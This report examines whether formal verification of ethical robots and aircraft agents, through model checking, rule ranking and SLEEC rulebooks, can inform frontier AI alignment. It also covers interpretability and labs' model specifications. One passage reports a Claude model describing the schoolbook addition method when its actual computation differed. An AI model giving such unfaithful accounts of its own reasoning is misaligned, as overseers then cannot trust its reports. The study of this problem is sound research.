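# Whether Model Checking in Machine Ethics Can Inform the Alignment of Frontier AI

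## The verification tradition and the question about frontier AI

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take ethical considerations into account when they decide. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) attribute the field's late start to two changes in how people use AI. First, machines that can injure us, such as driverless cars and home-care machines, now share our space. Industrial robots have long been strong enough to hurt someone, but they worked in closed-off areas that only trained staff could enter, and the machines that did share space with people, such as automatic pool cleaners, could not hurt them. Second, anyone can now take off-the-shelf machine-learning software and put it to uses its makers never foresaw. Older AI programs did one job in one setting, so their developers could deal with the ethical problems before release.

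Since the 2010s, a group of researchers, with the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher as its most regular authors, has taken an unusually strict approach to machine ethics. They build robots and software agents that make ethical choices by explicit rules, then prove that the agents follow those rules. Their examples include an unmanned aircraft that must choose among bad options in an emergency, and a small robot that gets in people's way to keep them from falling into a hole. This work, which this report calls the verification tradition, began before large language models came to dominate AI, and its agents are much smaller than those models. It is fair to ask whether it can help the people who now try to make those models behave well, and answering that requires some vocabulary from both fields.

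### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, sorts machines by how ethics enters into them. The lowest kind includes anything whose actions have any ethical consequences, such as a wristwatch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The highest kind is a full ethical agent, which has consciousness and free will, like a normal adult human. The distinction that matters here lies between these extremes.

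An *implicit* ethical agent has its ethics built into the design. For example, a cash machine checks that the customer has the funds and pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is close. Neither device contains any principles. An *explicit* ethical agent identifies the ethically relevant facts of a situation and works out what to do about them, even when its principles conflict. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agency was out of reach and implicit ethics was not enough.

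Dennis and Slavkovik are more reluctant. They prefer an implicit agent wherever one will do, because engineers can evaluate its choices while they build it. They reserve explicit ethics for settings too unpredictable or complex to think through beforehand. Explicit agents are therefore used where assurance is hardest to get, which largely explains why researchers in this tradition want proofs. In her lecture slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), Dennis also calls the group's approach "top-down", meaning that the designers choose an ethical theory and implement it. In a "bottom-up" approach, they would let the machine learn ethical behaviour from data.

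### An agent with readable reasons

Explicit agents in this tradition are usually BDI agents, programs that choose plans using explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. In this technical sense, a belief is an item in a list, such as "has money", and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) give an example of a plan in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. If the agent's goal is to eat, and it believes that it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. Anyone who wants to know why the agent went to the shop can find the line responsible. They contrast this with agents that run on neural networks, where the reasons for an action are often "quite opaque".

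A BDI agent rarely runs a whole machine. In the designs that Fisher and colleagues describe, ordinary control software does the flying or driving, and the agent above it steps in when there is a real choice to make. The software almost always reports to the agent whether a threshold has been crossed, rather than passing it raw sensor readings. This keeps the set of situations the agent can face small and countable, which the proofs depend on. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) makes this arrangement a design rule, under which readable components such as BDI agents should make the executive decisions so that engineers can verify them.

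### Specifications and model checking

To verify a choice one first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, against which to check it. The tradition writes its specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. Fisher and colleagues took one from the British rules for aircraft, which forbid taxiing without permission:

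□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

The box means "always", B means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "if … then". The whole formula means that, at every moment, if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to taxi.

Both halves of the formula are about the agent's beliefs. If the agent misheard the control tower, the aircraft could roll out without permission and the formula would still be true. Fisher and colleagues deliberately verify only the agent's choices and leave their effects in the world to other methods, partly because no model of the real world is exact, and partly because they want to distinguish a machine that causes harm through ignorance from one that knowingly picks the harmful option. Somebody else therefore has to show that the beliefs are reliable.

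*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) defines formal verification as assessing whether a specification in formal logic is true of a system. One way to do this is deductive proof, a step-by-step logical derivation, but the tradition mostly uses model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. Logicians write M ⊨ φ to mean that the property φ holds in the model M.

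A toy agent shows how this works. Dennis uses one with two yes-or-no beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path, which makes four combinations. Add a third belief, that someone nearby needs help, and there are eight. Suppose that the agent steers a delivery robot in a hospital. It goes down the following list and acts on the first line that applies:

1. If someone needs help, drive to them.
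2. If there is an obstacle, stop.
3. If there is a path, follow it.
4. Otherwise, wait.

The specification is that the robot never drives while it believes there is an obstacle. A model checker examines all eight belief states.

| Someone needs help | Obstacle | Path | Action | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | wait | holds |
| no | no | yes | follow path | holds |
| no | yes | no | stop | holds |
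| no | yes | yes | stop | holds |
| yes | no | no | drive to person | holds |
| yes | no | yes | drive to person | holds |
| yes | yes | no | drive to person | **fails** |
| yes | yes | yes | drive to person | **fails** |

The checker returns one of the failing states as a counterexample. A tester who tried an obstacle alone, and then a person in need alone, would have missed the failure. Swapping lines 1 and 2 makes the specification hold, but then the robot does nothing for a person in need whenever there is an obstacle. A better repair is to add a line at the top that tells the robot to stop and call a nurse if someone needs help and there is an obstacle. The specification then holds in all eight states. The designer also learns that two reasonable requirements conflict and that nobody had decided between them.

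Real agents change their beliefs as they run, so a real checker follows sequences of states. AJPF, the tradition's own tool, does this on the agent program itself rather than on a separate model of it. Whenever a perception might or might not arrive, AJPF explores both branches. If no branch breaks the property, the property holds in every run of the program, whatever the agent perceives. The computation required grows quickly, though, because each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, and twenty such beliefs produce more than a million.

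### Frontier systems and alignment

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, or an agent built on one. The same model may write software, give medical advice and operate a computer for someone. Its developers did not write down how it should do these tasks. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude models learn their own strategies while training on large amounts of data. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations a model performs for each word it writes, and they "arrive inscrutable" to the developers.

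Anthropic researchers looked inside a Claude model while it added 36 and 59 and found two computations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its explanation did not match the computation that produced the answer, whereas in a BDI agent such as the shopping agent, the reason one can read is the reason that determines the action.

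Researchers have since made progress on interpreting such models, but the large labs now have less hope of a complete account. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey adds that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model is doing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

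Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend. Much of the work at a frontier lab consists of training and testing. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes developing methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, then testing whether it remains honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) finds that machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in machines and draw on moral philosophy, while alignment researchers want machines to behave as people intend and rely on human feedback and consensus. Vishwanath and Slavkovik do not think either field is closer to securing ethical behaviour.

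The verification tradition has a way to rule something out, which training lacks. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, explain the difference in terms of probability. Training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some chance that it occurs, whereas a proof shows that a certain condition is unreachable, though only within the model of the system used in the proof.

### Three questions in one

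"Can the verification tradition inform the alignment of frontier AI?" runs together three questions that may well have different answers.

The verification tradition might inform the alignment of frontier AI in three ways. The first is through its tools, if someone can apply a model checker to a frontier system, or to some part of it, and get a verdict. The second is through its designs, which put a small, readable decision-maker in charge of components that are much harder to analyse. Developers might copy that arrangement even if no tool can analyse the inside of a large neural network. The third is through the way it poses the problem. Its researchers have to write down what the system must never do and what they assume about its surroundings, and they distinguish what the machine chose from what happened afterwards. Alignment researchers could adopt these habits without using a model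 checker.

The argument for reusing this work starts from the aircraft study, in which the agent chose among plans proposed by a separate planner that the researchers never verified. For the proof, as Dennis and Slavkovik recount, they replaced the planner with a component that produced plans at random, labelled with every combination of ethical faults, and showed that the agent still picked a plan only if all the others were worse. On the face of it, a language model could replace the planner without affecting the proof. Drechsler and Plump propose a similar scheme, in which an AI system suggests actions and a short conventional program ranks them by the ethical properties they violate. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI also want proofs about systems that contain learned parts. In their designs, a verifier shows that a system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical description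 of its surroundings. If any of these approaches works, alignment researchers can prove something useful about what a model is able to do without understanding the whole model.

The argument that the work is a dead end is that the proofs succeeded because the agents were small and legible. Three objections support this argument. The first is opacity, because a frontier system has no list of beliefs and plans for a checker to examine. Drechsler and Plump concede that verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques. The second is generality, because a rule about taxiing suits a machine that taxis, but nobody has a comparable rulebook for a machine that does almost anything. The third is open-ended input. The hospital robot can face eight situations, while a chatbot accepts any text, which someone or something must turn into yes-or-no facts before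 a checker can enumerate the possibilities. Researchers in the tradition recognize the trade-off. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report whose participants included Dennis and Fisher, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe that symbolic systems are often easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. They add that most autonomous systems in use today, of whatever kind, work only within carefully defined limits.

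## What was proved about ethical aircraft and robots

### An aircraft that runs out of plans

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an unmanned aircraft an ethical code to fall back on when its normal plans fail. The method goes back to their 2013 paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which worked through three emergencies in detail.

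The code is not used on an ordinary flight. The agent in charge of the aircraft picks from plans that programmers wrote in advance. The researchers assume these plans are ethical, having already verified that they obey the Rules of the Air. If the agent has no plan for its goal, or has tried its plans without reaching the goal, it requests new ones from a separate route planner. It sends the planner the goal and a list of current ethical concerns, such as not colliding with people. The planner labels each route it proposes with the concerns that the route might violate. The agent then compares the routes itself, using a ranking of the concerns that it does not share with the planner.

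Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in by hand for each emergency rather than building a general planner. They drew the emergencies from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a licensed private pilot.

In one scenario, an aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Lights run along both edges of the runway, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent has four concerns in this phase of flight, ranked from 1 (least serious) to 4 (most serious). The planner generates three routes for it to choose from.

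| Route | Concerns at risk, with their ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. When it compares two plans, it in effect cancels out the violations of equal rank that they share, then rejects the plan left with the more serious violation.

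The cancelling matters when an aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. Landing on an empty public road would put infrastructure at risk (4) and break the rule against flying below 500 feet (2). Landing in a field with overhead power lines would do both, and could also damage objects on the ground (3) and the aircraft itself (1). Landing in a field with people in it is the worst option, because hitting people has rank 5 in this emergency. The road and the power-line field tie on their worst violation. Once the shared violations cancel, the road has none left and the field still has two, so the agent lands on the road.

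Under this rule, no number of minor violations is as bad as one major violation. The labels also leave out how likely or how severe a violation would be, so a small chance of clipping a manned aircraft counts the same as a near-certain crash into it.

The ranking depends on the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. It can also differ from the researchers' general order, in which damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property. On the runway, hitting the lights is ranked worse than damaging the aircraft, perhaps because other pilots need the lights. The agent can be in only one phase at a time. If two phases overlapped, the agent might face two concerns that neither phase's ranking compares.

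### From a veto to a ranking

An *ethical governor* is a component that checks a machine's proposed actions against ethical rules before the machine takes them, much as some developers now screen the actions of language models. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the idea for military unmanned aircraft, and his governor forbids any plan that breaks a constraint. Dennis and colleagues put their governor inside the agent and replaced the veto with a ranking, so the agent may break a rule when every alternative is worse.

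A governor that could only veto actions would not be enough in the runway emergency. All three routes violate something, so the governor would forbid them all. With no brakes, the aircraft would then keep rolling towards the manned aircraft, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

### What the checker established about the aircraft

A model checker for agent programs can only examine ethics that appears in the agent's beliefs. In the 2013 version, Dennis and colleagues therefore made the agent record which plans it had tried and which concerns its current plan violated. They disliked this solution because beliefs added only for a proof can still affect how the program runs.

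They then checked an emergency in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner suggests three ways out:

- Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (2).
- Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (4).
- An emergency landing carries the same risk of collision (4), breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and might hit something on the ground (3).

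The checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that any of the plans could succeed or fail. With the names of the concerns spelled out, one of the four properties it verified was:

□(B concern(ground) → B others_violate(ground, aircraft))

This means that whenever the agent's chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, every plan it has not yet tried risks hitting either something on the ground or another aircraft. The remaining properties are matching statements about the other concerns. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

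Together, the four properties guarantee that the agent never picks a plan when an untried one has a milder worst violation. They do not determine which plan it picks when the worst violations are equally severe. For example, once turning left has failed, an agent that chose the emergency landing over the return to base would still satisfy all four properties, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Yet the agent ranks the landing as less ethical. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

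In the 2016 study, the researchers varied the situation in three ways, which Dennis lists in her slides. One was the test with random plans and every combination of violated concerns. In another, they fixed the plans and their consequences, varied which plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. In the third, they fixed the plans and varied which ones succeeded. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the agent executes the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

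### A robot that simulates its options

The 2015 study by Dennis and colleagues deals with a governor that works out consequences itself. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his team had built a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates each action open to a robot, predicts the outcome for everyone nearby, and removes the worse options before the robot chooses. They tested it on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, and used other e-pucks to play humans walking towards a hole. The robot could save a "human" by getting in its way, because the "humans" turned to avoid collisions. The robot succeeded every time with one human, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

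Those figures come from trials, but Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wanted a proof. Their checker works on Java programs and needs a finite number of states, so they rebuilt the robot's world as a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, while each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The prototype took less than a week to build.

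The engine first filters the available actions for human safety. For each action, it scores the severity of the predicted outcomes and adds up the scores for all the humans. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total, then filters those in the same way for the robot's own safety. Of the actions left, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Winfield's team suggested a score of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Suppose the robot uses these scores and has three possible moves.

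| Move | Total for humans | Total for robot |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the goal | 10 (a human falls in) | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) |
| Block the path from the edge of the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision and fall) |

The engine rules out moving towards the goal because a human would fall in. It then rules out blocking from the edge because the robot would fall in, which leaves the ordinary block. Because the scores are added up, three humans who each bump into the robot (12) count as worse than one human at the bottom of the hole (10). In the aircraft's ranking, by contrast, small harms never outweigh a large one.

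In *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the Verifiable Autonomy project's open notebook of the work, Dennis records that the engine originally scored an action by its worst outcome alone, so if one human was certain to fall in, saving the other made no difference to the score. She switched the scoring to totals so that the robot would at least save one. The chance that the first human fell in was 12.5% before the change and zero afterwards.

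### What the grid proofs show

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do. The robot cannot detect that a human is in danger until the human has moved. By then the robot has made its own first move, to a far corner that is the safe square nearest the goal, and the hole can lie between it and the second human. The engine allows this move because it simulates one action at a time and cannot detect that a harmless move will leave only harmful ones.

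Dennis and colleagues then proved a narrower property: if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. This holds for both humans, even though one would expect the robot to have to abandon one of them if both walk towards the hole at once. Whenever both humans moved together, the hole cut the robot off from the second one, so the robot had no safe path and the property held by default.

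The researchers also exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. For the second human, it returned 0.71875. The published paper gives this as the chance that the human falls in. In the Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook, the exported model has 58 states, and each calculation takes a few thousandths of a second. There, the same figure answers the query P=? [G (!brobothuman2hole)]. G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so this is the chance that the human never falls in, as far as the robot believes. The chance of a fall would then be about 28%. A later run might have given the same number for the opposite question, but it seems more likely that the paper dropped the "not". PRISM's arithmetic is not in doubt, but a person has to translate the formula into English, and no tool checked that translation.

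The team also verified the engine without the grid. The engine chose among four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human collides or the robot collides. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The checker established that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will make a human fall, it predicts the same of every other action. If it selects an action in which the robot falls, every other action would have made a human fall, a human collide or the robot fall too. The published paper gives no run times, but according to the notebook, checking one of these properties took almost two hours. When the team announced the paper, it called the work "only preliminary" and described this part as a proof about "a very abstract scenario" (University of Liverpool, 2014).

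### A verified layer on a walking robot

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the grid with a laboratory floor of three metres by two and a half in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used two NAO robots, which are small walking humanoids. One played the human, and the other had an *ethical layer* between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into movements.

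The layer simulates each proposed task. If every proposal would leave the human too close to danger, the layer adds three tasks of its own, each of which sends the robot to a point where it could step into the human's path. A governor that only screens proposals cannot add tasks. A BDI agent then compares the tasks using Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans first, obey them second and protect itself third. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, and do not recommend them as a real code of ethics. In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object, then walked towards it too. The robot cut the human off, then went to the object as ordered.

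For the 2015 study, the researchers rewrote the robot's program by hand so that they could check it. Bremner and colleagues later wrote software that extracts the decision rules from the robot's Python code and turns them into a model for the checker. This removes one opportunity for error, but the checker still examines a model, not the running code.

With two tasks to choose between, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker verified each of the three laws in under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the unfinished check after a week. The checker was exploring impossible cases, such as one in which task A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. After the researchers excluded these circular orderings, the check finished, but it took between 64 and 76 hours for each law. The model still had 1,708,076 states, more than a thousand times as many as with two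 tasks.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient for the proof, because the layer generates three when the human is in danger. In their trials, however, the robot compared five, because it also kept the two original proposals. The proof does not cover five tasks, though there is no obvious reason for the agent to go wrong with them, since it compares tasks in pairs. Bremner and colleagues believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory test.

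### What the proofs take for granted

In all three projects, the checker takes a set of labelled options and a ranking, and proves that the agent picks the least bad option by that ranking, but not that the labels are true. Suppose the airport worker is standing to the left of the runway and the planner fails to account for them. The planner labels the left turn only with damage to the aircraft and the lights, so the agent turns left and the aircraft hits the worker, even though every property the checker verified still holds.

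This limits how useful the proof would be if a language model replaced the planner. Whatever plans the model proposed, the agent would still choose correctly according to their labels. But if the model wrongly labelled a dangerous plan as harmless, the agent would treat it as harmless, and the proof would not protect against that error.

The predictions can also be wrong. Bremner and colleagues assume that a human walks in a straight line, is always heading for some object, and does not know which objects are dangerous. A real person may stop halfway or change direction. Even when a second robot played the human, the simulation predicted walking times inaccurately, and the ethical robot sometimes arrived from the side instead of directly in front. It still prevented the harm because the layer re-evaluated its options about once a second. This supports frequent replanning, which is not among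 the verified properties.

People also supply the ranking, and who should do so is disputed. Some numbers that look purely technical involve ethical choices too. Bremner and colleagues set the distance at which their robot counts as in danger, usually to 1.5 metres, and note that a larger distance could make the robot more likely to protect itself. A checker can confirm that the agent respects this threshold, but not that 1.5 metres is the right choice.

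The form of the ranking can also rule out a sensible policy. The consequence engine filters actions by their effects on humans before it takes effects on the robot into account. Dennis and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot represent a policy that allows a robot to stand a little too close to someone if that saves the robot from destruction.

Engineers can watch for some of these failures. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor, which runs alongside the robot and reacts if an assumption stops being true. Engineers can then tell that the robot is operating outside the conditions of the proof.

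### Why verify choices and not outcomes

A proof that an agent chooses well is weaker than a proof that nobody gets hurt. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept the weaker proof partly because we lack an exact model of the world, and partly because it matches how we judge people. We consider someone's behaviour safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could.

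Aircraft certification already relies on this standard. A safety case usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and goes no further into the pilot's intentions. With a BDI agent, an engineer can inspect the intentions. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the requirement as a formula:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

Here ◇ means "at some future moment" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) describes the aim as verifying what the system "tries to do and why it decided to try".

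The comparison with pilots is limited because pilots need more than good intentions to be allowed to fly. They also take medical examinations and flight tests. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognize this and call for a separate analysis of how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

Even so, checking choices can uncover serious faults. In one of the researchers' examples, a satellite has to stay on a set path. Nobody can prove that it always will, because a broken fuel line might push it off. The researchers could prove that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it forms an intention to return. When they tried to prove that it would eventually get back under suitable conditions, the attempt failed and exposed several bugs. For instance, if the satellite received an order to go somewhere else during the recovery, it could try to move to two places at once.

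Engineers can also combine a proof about a robot's choices with separate evidence about the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified that a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If engineers can show that its sensors detect people accurately, the robot will either find the survivor or leave an area that really is empty. If a survivor lies under rubble that the sensors cannot penetrate, the robot leaves them behind, even though the proof about its choice is still correct.

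## Writing ethics down as a specification

The proofs about aircraft and robots worked only because the agents were simple enough to check, but the specifications don't depend on that simplicity. "Choose a plan only if every other plan is worse" makes as much sense for a language model as for a BDI agent, even if nobody can prove that the model obeys it. If any part of the tradition carries over intact to frontier systems, it is most likely the practice of writing down what ethical behaviour requires and then looking for mistakes in the specification.

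### The house that would not evacuate

Ethics is hard to specify partly because people disagree about it. Dennis and Fisher (2024) use the trolley problem as their example in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about what to do, so there is no correct output to verify a machine against. A common response is to ask the stakeholders what they value and in what order. Designers then write those priorities explicitly into the agent, and the stakeholders approve them. On this view, nothing is left to verify because the agent is correct by construction.

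Dennis and Fisher reject this because of a mistake in one of their own systems. The system was an agent for a smart home, which could switch on the lights and try to evacuate the house. It reasoned by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets all of these conditions:

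- The action is not bad in itself.
- None of its intended consequences is bad, and at least one is good.
- No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
- The consequences add up to more good than bad.

The agent's knowledge of the house consisted of a few common-sense rules. People can see if there is daylight or the lights are on. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave and are safe. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use resources.

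Now suppose a fire breaks out at night. Turning on the lights and evacuating has a total value of 9, but the agent rules it out because the third condition forbids using something bad as a means to a good end. The lights are slightly bad, and the program counts them as a means to safety. It decides whether one thing causes another by removing the first and checking whether the second disappears. Without the lights, people cannot see to leave, so they are not safe.

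Everyone involved agreed that lives matter more than electricity. The fault came from how the theory combined with the facts, and a stakeholder who approved the model line by line could easily have missed it. The paper's simplified model also breaks another condition, which Dennis and Fisher do not mention, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence with a negative value. The system's developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a separate result of the lights being on. That result saves nobody, so it is not a means to anything.

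They sort the properties worth checking into two categories. The first covers whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always picks the option that theory ranks as least unethical. The proofs about Asimov's laws belong here. The second covers whether the designers chose the right rules, which can be tested with scenarios where the right answer is clear. For example, the house should evacuate whenever there is a fire, by day or by night. A faithful implementation of double effect would pass every check in the first category but fail this evacuation check.

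Scenario checks of this kind are useful beyond rule-based agents. Dennis and Fisher want their properties to apply to systems that learn their ethics from data, and they would have developers test for the properties when they can't prove them. They also imagine a system that learns its users' priorities, stores them as explicit rules, and rechecks itself against standard scenarios whenever the priorities change.

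### Rules with exceptions

*SLEEC rules* are a format for writing the rulebook that a machine with many duties needs. They are named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements they express. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out the full process in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Engineers first list what the machine can perceive and do. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others then choose principles such as autonomy, and find a stand-in for each that the machine can detect. For autonomy, this might be whether the person assents. Finally, the group writes rules of the form "when this happens, do that within so many minutes, unless …".

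One example is a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. When it is time for a meal, the robot reminds the user within ten minutes, or later if the user is busy.

Most of the ethics is in the "unless" clauses, and their order matters. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that coaches patients with diabetes. After a minute's rest, it shows the next exercise unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several of these conditions hold, the last one in the list wins, so the robot alerts a nurse instead of encouraging a patient who is in pain. The team also built software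 to enforce such rules while a robot runs.

De Sanctis and colleagues also asked experts which principle each rule served. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One expert considered this a legal requirement, while two others thought it protected the patient's autonomy. People can evidently agree on what a robot should do without agreeing on why, so concrete rules are easier to settle than the theories behind them.

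### Rules that cannot both be obeyed

Two of the home robot's rules deal with emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Both rules look reasonable, and a reviewer might well approve them one after the other. But suppose someone falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

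| Minutes after the fall | What happens | Smoke rule | Fall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person refuses help | does not apply yet | no call before minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | call by minute 3 | no call before minute 4 |
| 3 | The deadline passes | **broken if there was no call** | **broken if there was a call** |

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use the term *situational conflict* for a situation in which a robot has broken no rule so far but every possible continuation breaks one. Software can search for these conflicts automatically. One tool translates the rules into a language for timed processes and uses a model checker to compare them in pairs. Another, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rulebook into logic and uses a solver to check whether any continuation satisfies every rule.

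Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the contradiction, because the robot then always has time to call after the ban ends and before the smoke rule's deadline. But it also weakens the person's refusal when there is no fire. An exception for fires would leave the refusal intact the rest of the time, and the researchers give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the finished robot would run. A tool can prove that two rules clash, but there is usually more than one fix, and choosing between them is an ethical decision.

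Another flaw in the fall rule is that an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not call for help when help matters most. The repaired rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot must also be able to ask whether the person is okay and recognize an answer.

The tool in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) detects five kinds of flaw in a rulebook. A rule may clash with the others every time it applies, or only in certain situations. It may be redundant. The rulebook may be so strict that the machine cannot do its job, or so loose that it permits a harm that someone has specifically asked to rule out. To test for redundancy, the solver searches for behaviour that breaks one rule while obeying all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant. For example, a rule to call within five minutes of the smoke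 alarm would be redundant given the rule to call within two.

In a preliminary study, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules for various systems, and the tool found 40 problems, about one for every six rules. Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the tool's explanations and tested them on four people, who all understood and fixed problems faster than with the old version. This second test was very small, but the count of 40 problems comes from the earlier study.

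Some of these conflicts would also arise for general-purpose agents. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses LEGOS-SLEEC on a system that monitors patients. The tool found that if a patient withdraws consent for outdoor tracking while it is under way, the system fails one of its requirements whether it continues or stops. An AI agent that works on a task for hours may also lose a permission halfway through.

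### What AI laboratories write down

AI laboratories now publish long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave. In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced one that Anthropic uses in training. *Claude’s Constitution* states that it is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and that all other guidance should be consistent with it. It is written mainly for Claude, and it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects the model to reason with human concepts. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes it as an 84-page text meant to instil good judgement rather than lay down rules, apart from a few bright lines.

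The Model Spec of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was at first closer to a rulebook. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its goals, such as empowering users and preventing serious harm, can conflict, and told the model to handle conflicts by following a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that instructions have different levels of authority. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change.

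OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is based on five values, which ask the model to be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, respect human agency, and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

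This brings OpenAI's approach closer to Anthropic's, at least in presentation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases. In a SLEEC rulebook, the difficult cases are the ones that need an "unless" clause.

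The chain of command resembles the aircraft's ethical ranking, except that it ranks instructions by who gave them instead of ranking harms. It determines what happens if a user asks for something that OpenAI forbids, but it helps less when two of OpenAI's own principles conflict.

### Testing the documents for contradictions

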